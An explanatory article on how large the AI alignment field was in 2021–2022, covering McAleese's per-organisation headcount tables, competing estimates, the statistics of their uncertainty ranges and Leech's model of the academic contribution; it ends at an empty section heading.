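# How large was the AI alignment field in 2021–2022? The estimates of people, spending and concentration

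## What was being counted, and why people wanted a number

AI alignment is work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes research on how to make very capable systems do what people intend and on policies and institutions that might keep them safe. Many people also call it AI safety, and most people who tried to measure the field in 2021 and 2022 used the two names interchangeably. They left out more immediate problems, such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars, which other writers include in AI safety.

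Three companies building advanced AI employed alignment researchers: OpenAI in San Francisco; DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company; and Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started in 2021. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), an annual slide deck by two technology investors, described DeepMind's alignment team as the largest and most established. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) put that team at 20 to 25 full-time posts, out of more than 1,000 at the company.

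Outside the companies, the field included non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, and Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, both founded in 2021. University groups included the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Some people worked alone and posted their results online on the Alignment Forum. Much of the money and many of the staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The largest philanthropic funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology on the researcher Issa Rice's website, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made large grants to established organisations in 2020, while the smaller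 Long-Term Future Fund increasingly funded individuals.

### The argument from neglectedness

People wanted a headcount mainly because they gave or took advice about careers and donations. Effective altruists commonly judge a problem by how large it is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is, meaning how few people work on it and how little money it receives. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (80,000 Hours, 2022), a guide for people choosing a career, listed its estimate of about 300 workers under neglectedness. It also compared the around $50 million spent in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI with the billions spent on making AI more capable.

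The argument has three premises. The first is that an AI catastrophe would be extremely bad, so work to prevent it is very valuable. The second is that returns diminish, because the first researchers take the most promising openings and leave less for later ones. The third is that very few people work on the problem. The conclusion is that one more person or dollar does more good here than in a crowded field of similar importance, provided that progress is not much harder to make.

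McAleese (2022) explained in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that he was counting them because the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected it is. This holds if progress equals k × ln N, where N is the number of workers and k is a constant, because the next worker then adds about k/N. A newcomer adds about k/100 to a field of 100 people and k/400 to a field of 400, so the value of one more member differs by a factor of four depending on which of these disputed sizes is right.

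Whether a factor of four matters depends on the decision. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared his figure of about 100 alignment researchers with an estimate of more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, or making systems more powerful. At that ratio of 1,000 to 1, a fourfold error in the number of alignment researchers would hardly change a student's choice between the two fields. McAleese thought the capabilities estimate was far too high because he would count only people who advance the state of the art, but he agreed that capabilities researchers almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers.

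The advice could also change without a new headcount. On 30 June 2022 tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, argued that many effective altruists early in their careers should try the work for a few months, citing a field of only 100 to 200 people. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew that conclusion and pointed most of them towards AI governance instead, because governance had come to look more tractable than expected and alignment research less so.

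Some people in the field rejected the premise about returns. They thought that alignment lacked agreed problems for a large workforce to divide up, that newcomers took time from the few researchers most likely to find a way forward, and that big groups drift towards safe topics and easy measures of success. Their opponents replied that there were still surprisingly few lines of research and that more people would start more of them. If the first group was right, k/N overstates what a newcomer adds, and the true figure could be negative. A census cannot settle the disagreement, since both sides accepted that the field was small.

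A headcount also doesn't measure how many people would be enough. Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, announced a revised 80,000 Hours figure of 400, and one commenter could not tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted that to become 500 or 500,000. Another commenter suggested a bare minimum of a few thousand full-time workers, by analogy with similar past problems. Elsewhere on the forums, people spoke of tens of thousands for several decades. These are guesses about how hard the problem is, and better staff lists would not improve them.

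### Four choices behind every total

The estimates mostly counted people in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on alignment count as one FTE. The estimates also separated technical research (machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work on the safety of AI systems) from non-technical research (governance, policy and strategy). McAleese classed work about the field itself, including his own post, as non-technical.

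Mixing up the two kinds could make compatible estimates seem to conflict. Gavin Leech told tlevin that 100 to 200 was a serious undercount, since his own incomplete list from two years before had reached 300. But tlevin was counting only technical researchers, while Leech's list included strategy and policy people, whom he had put at about half of the field. Without them, his list comes to about 150, in the middle of tlevin's range.

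Even people who agree on these definitions have to decide whether motive or topic makes someone an alignment researcher. McAleese defined the field by its purpose, as work done to reduce existential risk. But staff pages don't show people's motives, and for DeepMind and OpenAI he drew partly on the author lists of safety papers. An engineer who studies the inner workings of neural networks in order to sell more reliable software would count by topic but not by motive, while someone who takes an ordinary product job at an AI company in the hope of making the company more careful would count only by motive.

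Estimates also depend on how students and part-timers are counted. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of whom he knew to be full-time. He also listed 41 people at CHAI, where tlevin could find only 24 staff, including visiting fellows and assistants. Leech explained that he had counted doctoral students. When tlevin asked him for a current figure in 2022, Leech guessed that 600 people were seriously working on at least one alignment project. Asked for full-time equivalents, he guessed 350, but requested that nobody treat that figure as authoritative.

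Anyone counting the field must also decide whether to include the managers, administrators and fundraisers who support the researchers. McAleese left them out. Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles. That estimate was very uncertain and came to about twice his number of direct workers.

The last choice is whether to count academics whose work is related to alignment but who do not think of themselves as part of the field. Leech argued for counting some of them. The weakest form of his claim is that at least some work on current systems will probably help with aligning much more capable ones. He acknowledged the objection that most of these researchers are not trying to solve that problem, and he applied discounts for it. There are far more such academics than declared alignment researchers, so even a steep discount can leave a large number.

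An invented university laboratory of ten people illustrates the combined effect. Two scientists work full-time on alignment because they fear a catastrophe. An engineer works full-time on the same project but cares only about reliable software. The professor spends half her week on the project, and two doctoral students spend all of theirs. An administrator and a computing manager keep the lab running. The remaining two researchers study why image classifiers fail in bad weather, and someone counting generously might credit a quarter of their time to alignment. Each row of the table relaxes one more counting rule.

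| Rule | Who comes in | Running headcount | Running FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time research staff with the right motive only | Two scientists | 2 | 2 |
| Topic is enough, whatever the motive | Engineer | 3 | 3 |
| Students and part-timers count | Professor, two doctoral students | 6 | 5.5 |
| Support staff count | Administrator, computing manager | 8 | 7.5 |
| Related academic work counts | Two image-classifier researchers | 10 | 8 |

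One visitor to a hypothetical laboratory could count two alignment workers and another could count ten, and both could be right if they defined alignment work differently. That fivefold difference is slightly wider than the gap between the published totals for the whole field, which ran from under 100 to about 400. Real laboratories will not all divide up this way, but definitions alone could account for much of the disagreement between those totals.

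### The figures in circulation

In September 2022, McAleese began a count that ended near 400. He first listed the figures people were already quoting, including five for technical researchers: about 50, fewer than 100, about 100, 100 to 200, and about 150. As far as their origins can be traced, only the figure of fewer than 100 is based on a count.

McAleese attributed "fewer than 100" to a presentation about 2021, very probably the Hogarth and Benaich slide deck of October 2021. Hogarth and Benaich wrote on one slide that fewer than 100 researchers worked on alignment across seven leading organisations, including both companies and academic laboratories, and cited primary research by their own team. Their summary also gives a smaller number, fewer than 50 full-time researchers at "the major AI labs", which presumably covers only the companies. If the deck was the source, McAleese left out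 the restriction to seven organisations and listed the figure as fewer than 100 people working full-time on technical alignment. Hogarth and Benaich did not count independent researchers or smaller groups, so their figure would have been compatible with a total between 100 and 200 for the whole field.

The next edition changed the scope again. State of AI Report's *2022 report launch* (2022) estimated that there were 300 safety researchers at large AI labs, up from under 100 the year before. The 2021 slide covered long-term alignment research and expressly left out safety work on nearer-term problems, whereas the 2022 announcement refers to safety researchers in general. Some of the apparent tripling may well come from the wider label.

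The figure of about 50 is the hardest to assign to a year. McAleese took it from a Vox article and listed it under 2020. The article was probably Vox's explainer on AI risk, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which was first published on 21 December 2018 and reposted in the EA Handbook in November 2020. Unless Vox updated the number later, it describes the field two years earlier than McAleese's list implies, and using it as the 2020 point on a growth curve would make the curve too steep after 2020.

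Todd's figure of about 100 came from a 2022 Twitter thread in which he argued that AI safety was not saturated. It was a Fermi estimate that multiplied two rough guesses, about ten groups and about ten researchers in each. He put the 2017 figure at about 30 people. On 3 October 2022, in a comment under McAleese's post, he called the thread "off the top of head" and said that it missed the last year of growth. By then he was using 300 for technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

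tlevin arrived at the range of 100 to 200 partly through feedback from readers, who said that the "under 1,000" in a first draft of the post was far too high. The published range therefore reflects what well-connected people believed in the summer of 2022. That is some evidence, because many people in the field knew one another, but nobody had gone through a list of names to get the range. The figure of about 150 comes from a LessWrong post of the same year on whether researchers were too pessimistic about alignment. The post gives the number in passing, without a source, and a few paragraphs later rounds it to "around one hundred".

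## Counting researchers organisation by organisation

McAleese reached his own figure by listing organisations, estimating how many people at each worked full-time on AI safety, and adding these up. He counted anyone doing the work as a "researcher", including engineers and analysts as well as scientists. The Fund for Alignment Research, a non-profit that started in 2022, had four research scientists and five research engineers, so counting only scientists would have reduced its total from nine to four.

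He ranked four kinds of evidence by how much he trusted them. He most trusted organisations' web pages listing their researchers, followed by what people who worked there told him. His third source was scripts that collected publications and counted the distinct authors. For DeepMind he used papers the company had tagged as safety research, and for OpenAI he sorted the papers by hand. He trusted LinkedIn's employee figures least.

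All four can mislead. A staff page may include advisers and affiliates who do little of the work. A search of papers may include someone who co-wrote one safety paper but spent most of the year on something else, and it would miss a full-time safety researcher who published nothing. LinkedIn's figures cover a company's whole workforce, so they are of little help where only a few people work on safety.

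For each group he gave a central estimate and a 95% confidence interval, meaning a range he judged 95% likely to contain the true number. He had no random sample from which to calculate these ranges. The table gives his figures for technical research, including two small university groups he added in February 2023.

| Group | Kind | Central | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Mostly independents, trainees and students | 80 | 15 | 150 |
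| CHAI | University | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| DeepMind | Company | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | Company | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Anthropic | Company | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| MIRI | Non-profit | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Fund for Alignment Research | Non-profit | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| GoodAI | Company | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | University | 10 | 5 | 30 |
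| Conjecture | Company | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Sam Bowman's group | University | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | University | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| David Krueger's group | University | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | University | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Aligned AI | Company | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Apart Research | Non-profit | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | University | 3 | 2 | 8 |
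| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, Prague | University | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Non-profit | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Encultured AI | Company | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **277** | **99** | **558** |

A second table of 13 rows covered non-technical research and came to 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203. None of its rows had a central estimate above 10. Together, the two tables give a total of 363 people, with a range of 140 to 761.

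McAleese reached the familiar figure of 400 by rounding 277 up to 300 and 86 up to 100, then adding them. The rounding added 37 people to the total, more than he counted in any row except "Other". He had some reason to round up, because he thought he had probably missed some groups. But he also wrote in his conclusions that, to be conservative, the right order of magnitude was around 100.

### The 80 people outside the listed groups

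The "Other" category makes up 29% of the technical total. McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in roughly the previous six months and kept those who did not work for another group in the table. About 80 people remained, including independent researchers such as John Wentworth, students writing theses on AI safety, and people in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

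McAleese had at first treated the forum's authors as a separate group, without checking where each of them worked. Two days after he published the count, a reader named Thomas Kwa pointed out that most of them were already included elsewhere in it. Paul Christiano of ARC, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had all written some of that year's top posts, so each was counted twice. The new row, which McAleese announced on 2 October, removed duplicates of this kind.

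However, looking up people's employers did not show whether those without one worked full-time on alignment. Leech knew only 39% of the forum authors in his 2020 count to be full-time. If the same share held for the 80 people in "Other", that row would fall to about 31 and the technical total to about 228. The true share was probably higher, since Leech counted only the people he knew about and more funding had reached independent researchers by 2022. Still, nobody could confirm or rule out a correction of about 50 people from staff pages.

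Trainees are another doubtful case. Kwa thought SERI MATS had about 31 fellows in summer 2022. If the row counted all of them, they made up more than a third of its total. Hilton later excluded people who were still building their skills, and a strict reading of that rule would exclude most of these fellows.

The figure of 80 also appears to conflict with another number in the same post. In a passage on productivity, McAleese wrote that about 80 people had posted on the forum in the past six months. If that was every author, removing those at ARC, MIRI, DeepMind and the other listed groups should have left fewer than 80. His worked example, though, treats the 80 as people who had posted exactly once. He fitted a curve in which the number of authors with X posts is 80 / X^2.3, which gives about 115 authors when summed over all values of X. On that reading, about 35 of them worked for listed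 groups, which is believable. The row's estimate may therefore be right, but it depends on a list of names that he sorted alone.

### What readers changed

Kwa was one of several readers who sent corrections, and McAleese made most of his changes within four days. The table shows some of the rows that readers questioned or McAleese revised. The organisations in it include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge; and Epoch, which studies trends in AI.

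| Row | Earlier figure | Final figure | Evidence or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, technical | 30 | 25 | 40 names on the website, 32 of them students or interns |
| MIRI, technical | 15 | 10 | One leader and nine research staff on the website |
| OpenAI, non-technical | 5 | 10 | A reader said there were more than five |
| DeepMind, non-technical | 5 | 10 | No separate explanation |
| Epoch, non-technical | 10 | 4 | One reader had heard about three, another said at least five |
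| CSER, non-technical | 5 | 3 | About three research staff among many affiliates and advisers |
| CSET, non-technical | 10 | 10 | A reader said well under ten worked on safety |

Counts of alignment researchers at CHAI differed widely. One reader of its staff page found perhaps six people doing recognisable alignment research: the director, Stuart Russell, two researchers, and two or three of the six research fellows. McAleese counted two researchers, six fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns, or 40 people. He regarded graduate students and interns as full-time researchers, but he doubted that all 40 worked full-time at CHAI and suspected that he had counted some of them elsewhere, so he settled on 25. Like Leech and tlevin before them, McAleese and his critic disagreed about whom to include, which a better staff page would not have resolved.

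McAleese and a reader called Mauricio disagreed about how many people at CSET focused on safety. Mauricio had it "on good word" that well under ten did. McAleese kept his figure of ten because he saw a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 researchers around them, and more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. But AI governance covers more than preventing a catastrophe, so the publications are weak evidence that ten people met McAleese's own definition. Mauricio's case seems stronger, although accepting it would remove only a few people from the total.

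Mauricio wanted larger cuts to the non-technical total, which he calculated should fall from 93 to about 55. McAleese accepted many of his points and deleted two organisations that had no full-time researchers, but he also added eight people at the think tank Rethink Priorities, five at Open Philanthropy and ten in a new "Other" row, so the total fell only to 86. Mauricio still thought the "Other" row should have been about four.

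McAleese published his count and invited corrections, which brought in knowledge that one person working from websites would not have had. This worked best for organisations that forum readers knew well. None of the changes he announced affected his technical figure for Anthropic, the only technical row he marked as low-confidence. He also deleted his rows for Google Brain and Meta because he knew very little about them. Deleting a row has the same effect on the total as entering zero, so the range no longer reflected his uncertainty about those two companies.

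The technical figure of 20 for OpenAI was also left unchanged, although there were grounds to question it. In a later exchange under the post, one participant thought that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had probably had only five to ten members before the company expanded it in 2023. The two numbers do not necessarily conflict, because other OpenAI staff may have done safety research outside that team, but the gap is as large as the count's entire figure for MIRI.

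### How wide the range should be

McAleese got his range of 99 to 558 by adding up the low estimates for all 22 groups, then the high ones. The total can be as low as 99 only if every group is at the bottom of its range. If each group independently had a 2.5% chance of being that low, the chance of all 22 being that low would be 0.025^22, or less than one in 10^35. His range therefore makes sense as a 95% interval for the total only if the errors for different groups tend to go in the same direction.

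The usual way to combine independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. This is the root-sum-of-squares rule in *Combined Standard Uncertainty*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CHAI's low value is 20 below its central estimate and DeepMind's is 15 below. The rule gives a combined error of √(20² + 15²) = 25, less than the sum of 35, because an overestimate for one organisation will sometimes offset an underestimate for the other.

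Applying the rule to all 22 rows gives a margin of about 74 (√5,416) below the central total and about 97 (√9,485) above it. The range for technical researchers narrows to 203 to 374, and the range for technical and non-technical researchers together becomes 288 to 469.

"Other" accounts for 78% of the sum of squares on the low side, so perfect knowledge of the remaining 21 groups would raise the lower end only from 203 to 212. Better data on the forum authors would have improved the count most.

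Calculating the upper and lower margins separately is only a rough method. *Asymmetric Errors* (2024), a statistics paper, rejects it because the combined error stays as lopsided as the individual errors, whereas the sum of many independent errors should be closer to a symmetrical bell curve. Most rows also have a larger margin above the central estimate than below it, which makes the expected total somewhat higher than 277. Modelling each side of every row as half a bell curve gives an expected total of about 298 and a range of about 213 to 383. This correction moves each end of the range by about ten people, which is too little to matter.

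Independence is a much bigger assumption. When errors move together, the full rule in NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* adds a covariance term for each pair. If the errors for CHAI and DeepMind always moved together, this term would add 2 × 20 × 15 = 600 to the sum of squares. The margin would be √1,225 = 35, the same as adding 20 and 15.

The errors in this count probably move together, because McAleese made every estimate himself and used the same definition throughout. A stricter rule about students would lower the figures for CHAI, the other university groups and "Other". A stricter rule about what counts as safety work at a company that also sells AI would lower the figures for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese described his figure for CHAI as conservative, and said the same of an early figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, so he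 may have estimated cautiously in many rows.

The next table shows how much this matters. In its two middle rows, errors are assumed to be fully shared among the eight university groups and "Other", and fully shared among the three AI companies. Errors for the ten remaining groups are treated as independent in every row except the last.

| Assumption about the errors | Range for technical researchers |
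|---|---|
| All independent | 203–374 |
| Shared within the universities and "Other", and within the AI companies | 162–443 |
| Shared across the universities, "Other" and the AI companies | 130–508 |
| All in the same direction | 99–558 |

The third assumption seems the most realistic for anyone unsure where the field's boundary lies, and it gives a range much closer to McAleese's published range than to the independent one. His simple addition makes the range somewhat too wide, because an out-of-date website at Redwood has no bearing on whether Conjecture's is current. But it is a better guide than the range of 200 to 375, which would suit only someone who accepted all his decisions about whom to include and whose one worry was mistakes in applying them. Hilton also kept the range wide when he reused these estimates with minor changes to the categories, giving a 90% interval of 110 to 552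 technical researchers.

### Groups and people missing from the list

These ranges cover only the groups that McAleese listed. Any group he had not heard of counts as zero, with no margin of error, so the true total could be higher than 558.

His recount three years later, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives some idea of what the 2022 table missed. It lists 17 technical groups or individual researchers with starting dates in 2022 or earlier and no obvious counterpart in that table. At the sizes he gave them in 2025, they total 117 full-time equivalents. About two-thirds of these are at universities, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and ten each in the groups of Sharon Li at Wisconsin and Yaodong Yang at Peking University.

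The 117 should not be added to the 277, because some of these groups may have been much smaller in 2022 or may have turned to safety later, and some of their members may already have been among the 80 forum authors. But if half of that capacity existed in 2022 and the first count missed it, the central estimate would rise to about 335, an increase that would roughly cancel the correction for part-time forum authors.

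Company staff who worked on safety part-time are harder to count. Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked why its figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low. McAleese replied that he had based them partly on published research agendas and results, and had included teams working full-time on technical safety. He acknowledged that many other employees might sometimes work on safety and add considerably to the effective total. His 2022 count was in full-time equivalents, so in principle it covered such people, but outsiders cannot see how much time engineers outside the safety teams spend on safety. If 200 of them each spent a tenth of their week on it, they would add 20 full-time equivalents, as many as he estimated for all of OpenAI.

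The recount could also have missed academics. A researcher at CHAI objected that it counted people at AI safety organisations, whereas many academics worked on safety without using that label or joining such a group. McAleese agreed that his count would leave out, for example, someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods.

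The forum search could not make up for this, because it found only people who posted on one website, and most of that site's users already saw themselves as part of the field. In a 2024 forum thread, *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese wrote that he suspected the number of people working on AI safety had grown faster in academia than in new effective altruist organisations. If so, he thought, the true total could be much higher than his model's estimate.

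## Estimating the academic work that staff lists leave out

Two years before McAleese's first count, Leech tried to estimate how much academics contributed to alignment without belonging to any group a census would list. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he compared them with what he called "EA safety", which included MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. He thought perhaps a third of EA safety took place at universities, and left that part out of his academic total to avoid counting it twice.

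Nobody could list the other academics by name, because many of them did not describe their work as alignment research. Leech gave the example of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on several relevant topics without mentioning alignment. It was one of the groups missing from McAleese's 2022 table.

Leech therefore started with all academic computer scientists working on AI, an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 people, and estimated how much of their work was relevant. He relied on overlaps between capabilities research, short-term safety research (making existing systems reliable) and long-term safety research (keeping far more advanced systems under control). For example, if noise in the input can reliably break a system, that is both a safety problem and a limit on what the system can do. Research on transparency, which helps people see what a system has learned, contributes to all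 three. Transparency was a core mechanism in six of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

### How the model works

Leech's formula for the relevant share of academic AI work is:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety.
- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
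- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The term C × CS × SL covers capabilities researchers whose work also makes current systems safer, which in turn helps with long-term safety. S × SL covers people who work on short-term safety directly. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the size of the relevant workforce.

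Leech set out his own values in a linked spreadsheet. The values below are only illustrative, although there is now some data on S. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of all AI research was related to safety, very broadly defined. If there are 90,000 academics, and S is 2%, C is 80%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%, then the capabilities term is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.4%, and the short-term safety term is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%. SR is therefore 0.6%, which gives 540 relevant academics.

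Leech then applied an 80% discount, counting each unit of this academic work as a fifth of a unit of work aimed explicitly at advanced AI. In the example, 540 academics count as 108 dedicated alignment researchers. The table shows how the result changes when one value changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 108 |
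| S doubled to 4% | 720 | 144 |
| CS doubled to 10% | 900 | 180 |
| SL halved to 5% | 270 | 54 |
| SL cut to 1% | 54 | 11 |

SL is a guess that multiplies both terms, so halving it would halve the final estimate. The uncertainty about the number of academics matters much less, because using 84,000 or 103,000 instead of 90,000 would change the estimate only to 101 or 124.

SL is also the hardest value to measure, because it depends on how closely future AI resembles current systems. Leech acknowledged that the relevance of academic work could be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate kinds of problem. He also used the same SL for both terms, although someone who improves safety as a by-product of capabilities research may be less likely to help with long-term safety than someone who chose to work on safety. Halving SL for the capabilities term alone would reduce the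 example from 108 to 72.

Raising the discount has the same effect on the total as lowering SL. An SL of 10% with an 80% discount gives the same answer as an SL of 2% with no discount. Leech relied on the overlap values to account for most academics not trying to solve alignment, so a critic who raises the discount for that reason may be deducting for it twice.

### Why Leech thought the contribution was large

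Leech justified the discount by citing academia's paperwork, short-termism, conformity and incentives to publish quickly. He set it very high for the sake of argument, because he wanted a lower bound. He also left out academia's advantages, including access to government money, influence over policy and students, and senior researchers who can train others. His model excluded companies, whose published AI research he put at about a tenth of academia's, and academics outside technical AI.

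Even so, he concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as EA safety's. He was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the specific numbers, and he warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs. He also declared a conflict of interest because he was a doctoral student.

Leech checked the size of EA safety against several lists. One was the 94 Alignment Forum authors, 37 of whom he knew to be full-time. Another was a review of work published in 2019 by the forum writer Larks, which included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. Larger lists were less useful. A mailing list for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, almost all junior, and Issa Rice's AI Watch database listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks.

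Assuming EA safety had about 110 researchers, academia would match it after the 80% discount if only 0.6% of academic AI work were relevant. That threshold is low enough that Leech's conclusion could survive large errors in his individual guesses, but it depends heavily on the discount. A commenter, Vojta, was unsure whether working on a relevant topic without knowing about the risk would reduce the useful work by 10% or by 98%. With a 98% discount, about 6% of academic AI work would have to be relevant.

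Leech also looked for academic results that might help with alignment. He listed nine, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs designed to make it fail. But Larks had found about 50 paper-sized pieces of EA safety work in 2019 alone, and Leech thought two of those were more significant than his academic examples. This counts against his conclusion, because the academic examples came from about two decades of research. He replied that he had not searched systematically, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more.

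### The case for a larger discount

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, made that criticism of the nine examples. He gave about 30% weight to Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that academic work deserved a larger discount. He thought alignment probably required focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of the core problems. He estimated that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which he said implied a discount much higher than 80%.

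Shlegeris's estimate would imply a discount of about 91% in the example above. If 110 EA safety researchers did 70% of the valuable work, everyone else did as much as another 47 such researchers would have, and 47 is about 9% of 540. This reduces academia's contribution from 108 to 47, a smaller disagreement than his objection suggests. Even on his figures, people outside EA safety did 30% of the valuable work, and a staff list would miss most of them.

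Leech agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way. He had used headcounts because they were relatively easy to get. He had also assumed that general AI research skills transfer fairly well to alignment, and suggested that this might be where the two of them really disagreed.

Another commenter argued that research should count as a contribution to safety only if it advances safety more than capabilities. He thought almost all EA safety work passed this test, while most mainstream AI research was neutral or favoured capabilities. This objection applies most to the capabilities term, which accounts for two-thirds of the 540 relevant academics in the example. Without that term, 180 remain, or 36 after the discount.

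A separate comment under the post gave a partial answer, taken from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that companies have a commercial reason to solve some small alignment problems. A company that wants to sell a house-cleaning robot, for example, must first stop it from destroying cushions to get at the dust. The commenter also warned that this could be a liability if methods that worked on weak systems gave only weak protection while helping companies build stronger ones. When Leech summed up the responses to his post, he wrote that his model's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

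### Every problem has neighbours

Benjamin Todd accepted Leech's central point but thought it applied to most of the problems that effective altruists work on, so it would lower the priority of AI safety relative to another problem only if AI safety received more help from neighbouring research than that problem did. Another commenter said that many academics study animals and some of their findings are relevant to animal welfare, but that it would be strange to conclude from this that animal welfare has plenty of researchers.

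This objection is strong against adding Leech's academics to the count for AI safety and then comparing the total with a narrower count for another problem, but weaker against estimating them at all. Leech replied that the absolute amount of work still matters, because people planning alignment research need to know whether thousands of capable newcomers are likely to join them. He also did not expect his estimate to change AI safety's priority, since the field would still be tiny compared with the investment in capabilities.

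The objection also explains why 80,000 Hours usually counted only direct effort when judging how neglected a problem was. It accounted for indirect effort when judging how much difference extra direct work would make. Hilton therefore left indirect work out of his 2023 figure, although he used an adapted version of Leech's model as one of his three inputs.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whose group McAleese had counted, objected to this emphasis on people working "directly" on existential risk. In a January 2023 comment on Hilton's post, he wrote that it discounted many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from work that did count. He also argued that the people counted did not know the most effective ways to reduce the risk, and that what little consensus they had probably came partly from their community's insularity.

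He also worried about how the number would affect people. He thought it encouraged an "us-vs-them" mindset at a time when more AI researchers were becoming concerned about powerful AI of their own accord, and he wanted to welcome them instead of implying that they didn't count. These are reasons to present an estimate carefully, but they don't make it inaccurate.

His point about indistinguishable work affects the estimate. If two papers contain the same result, it is hard to see why one should count for only a fifth as much because its author was not worried about a catastrophe. Shlegeris could reply that motive affects which questions people choose, so researchers who are not thinking about advanced AI will rarely produce the same papers. People could check how often they do.

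### How to test the competing estimates

In one possible test, a panel that included both sympathisers and critics of academia would choose important alignment results from after 2020. Researchers would list the earlier papers that each result relied on and remove the names and affiliations. Assessors would then judge how much each paper had helped, and the researchers would add up the credit by type of institution only after the judging. A share of around 70% for EA-linked groups would support Shlegeris, while one nearer half would support Leech. Some assessors would still recognise famous papers, and even a perfect test would not show that the later results made a catastrophe less likely.

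Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured parts of this, but none of those described here made such an assessment. The most relevant, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and identified 2,328 safety papers. Of the roughly 2,300 whose full text was available, only about 600 had a confirmed link to one of the safety organisations, training programmes or funders that the study tracked. The linked share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, which fits Leech's prediction that work outside the dedicated groups would grow faster.

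But these figures measure the number of papers, not their value. If Shlegeris's 70% applied to this collection, the average linked paper would have to be worth between six and seven times as much as the average of the others. That is possible, especially since the study did not score papers for their relevance to existential risk. The comparison is also rough, because some of the tracked organisations were outside effective altruism, and conference papers exclude the forum posts where alignment researchers published much of their work.

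*What holds AI safety together* mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that universities were at the centre of the network and the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, compared papers from five companies and six leading American universities and found that company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. But they chose the most influential institutions, so they left out most of the scattered academics whose number Leech was trying to estimate.

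Anna Thieser, one of the co-authorship study's researchers, said her team considered using citations to trace influence but decided against it because they could not find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and because a citation can mean many different things. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* did use citations to study 399,881 AI papers, separating how visible a paper was from how far it redirected later research, but it covered AI in general.

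Citations would also miss academic work that alignment researchers reinvented because they had not read it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, some researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability often rediscovered existing methods. In such cases the academic work was relevant, as assumed in Leech's model, but it saved nobody any effort. An assessment would have to record relevance and use separately, because a large academic literature could be highly relevant but little used.

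## The 80,000 Hours estimates of 300 and then 400 people

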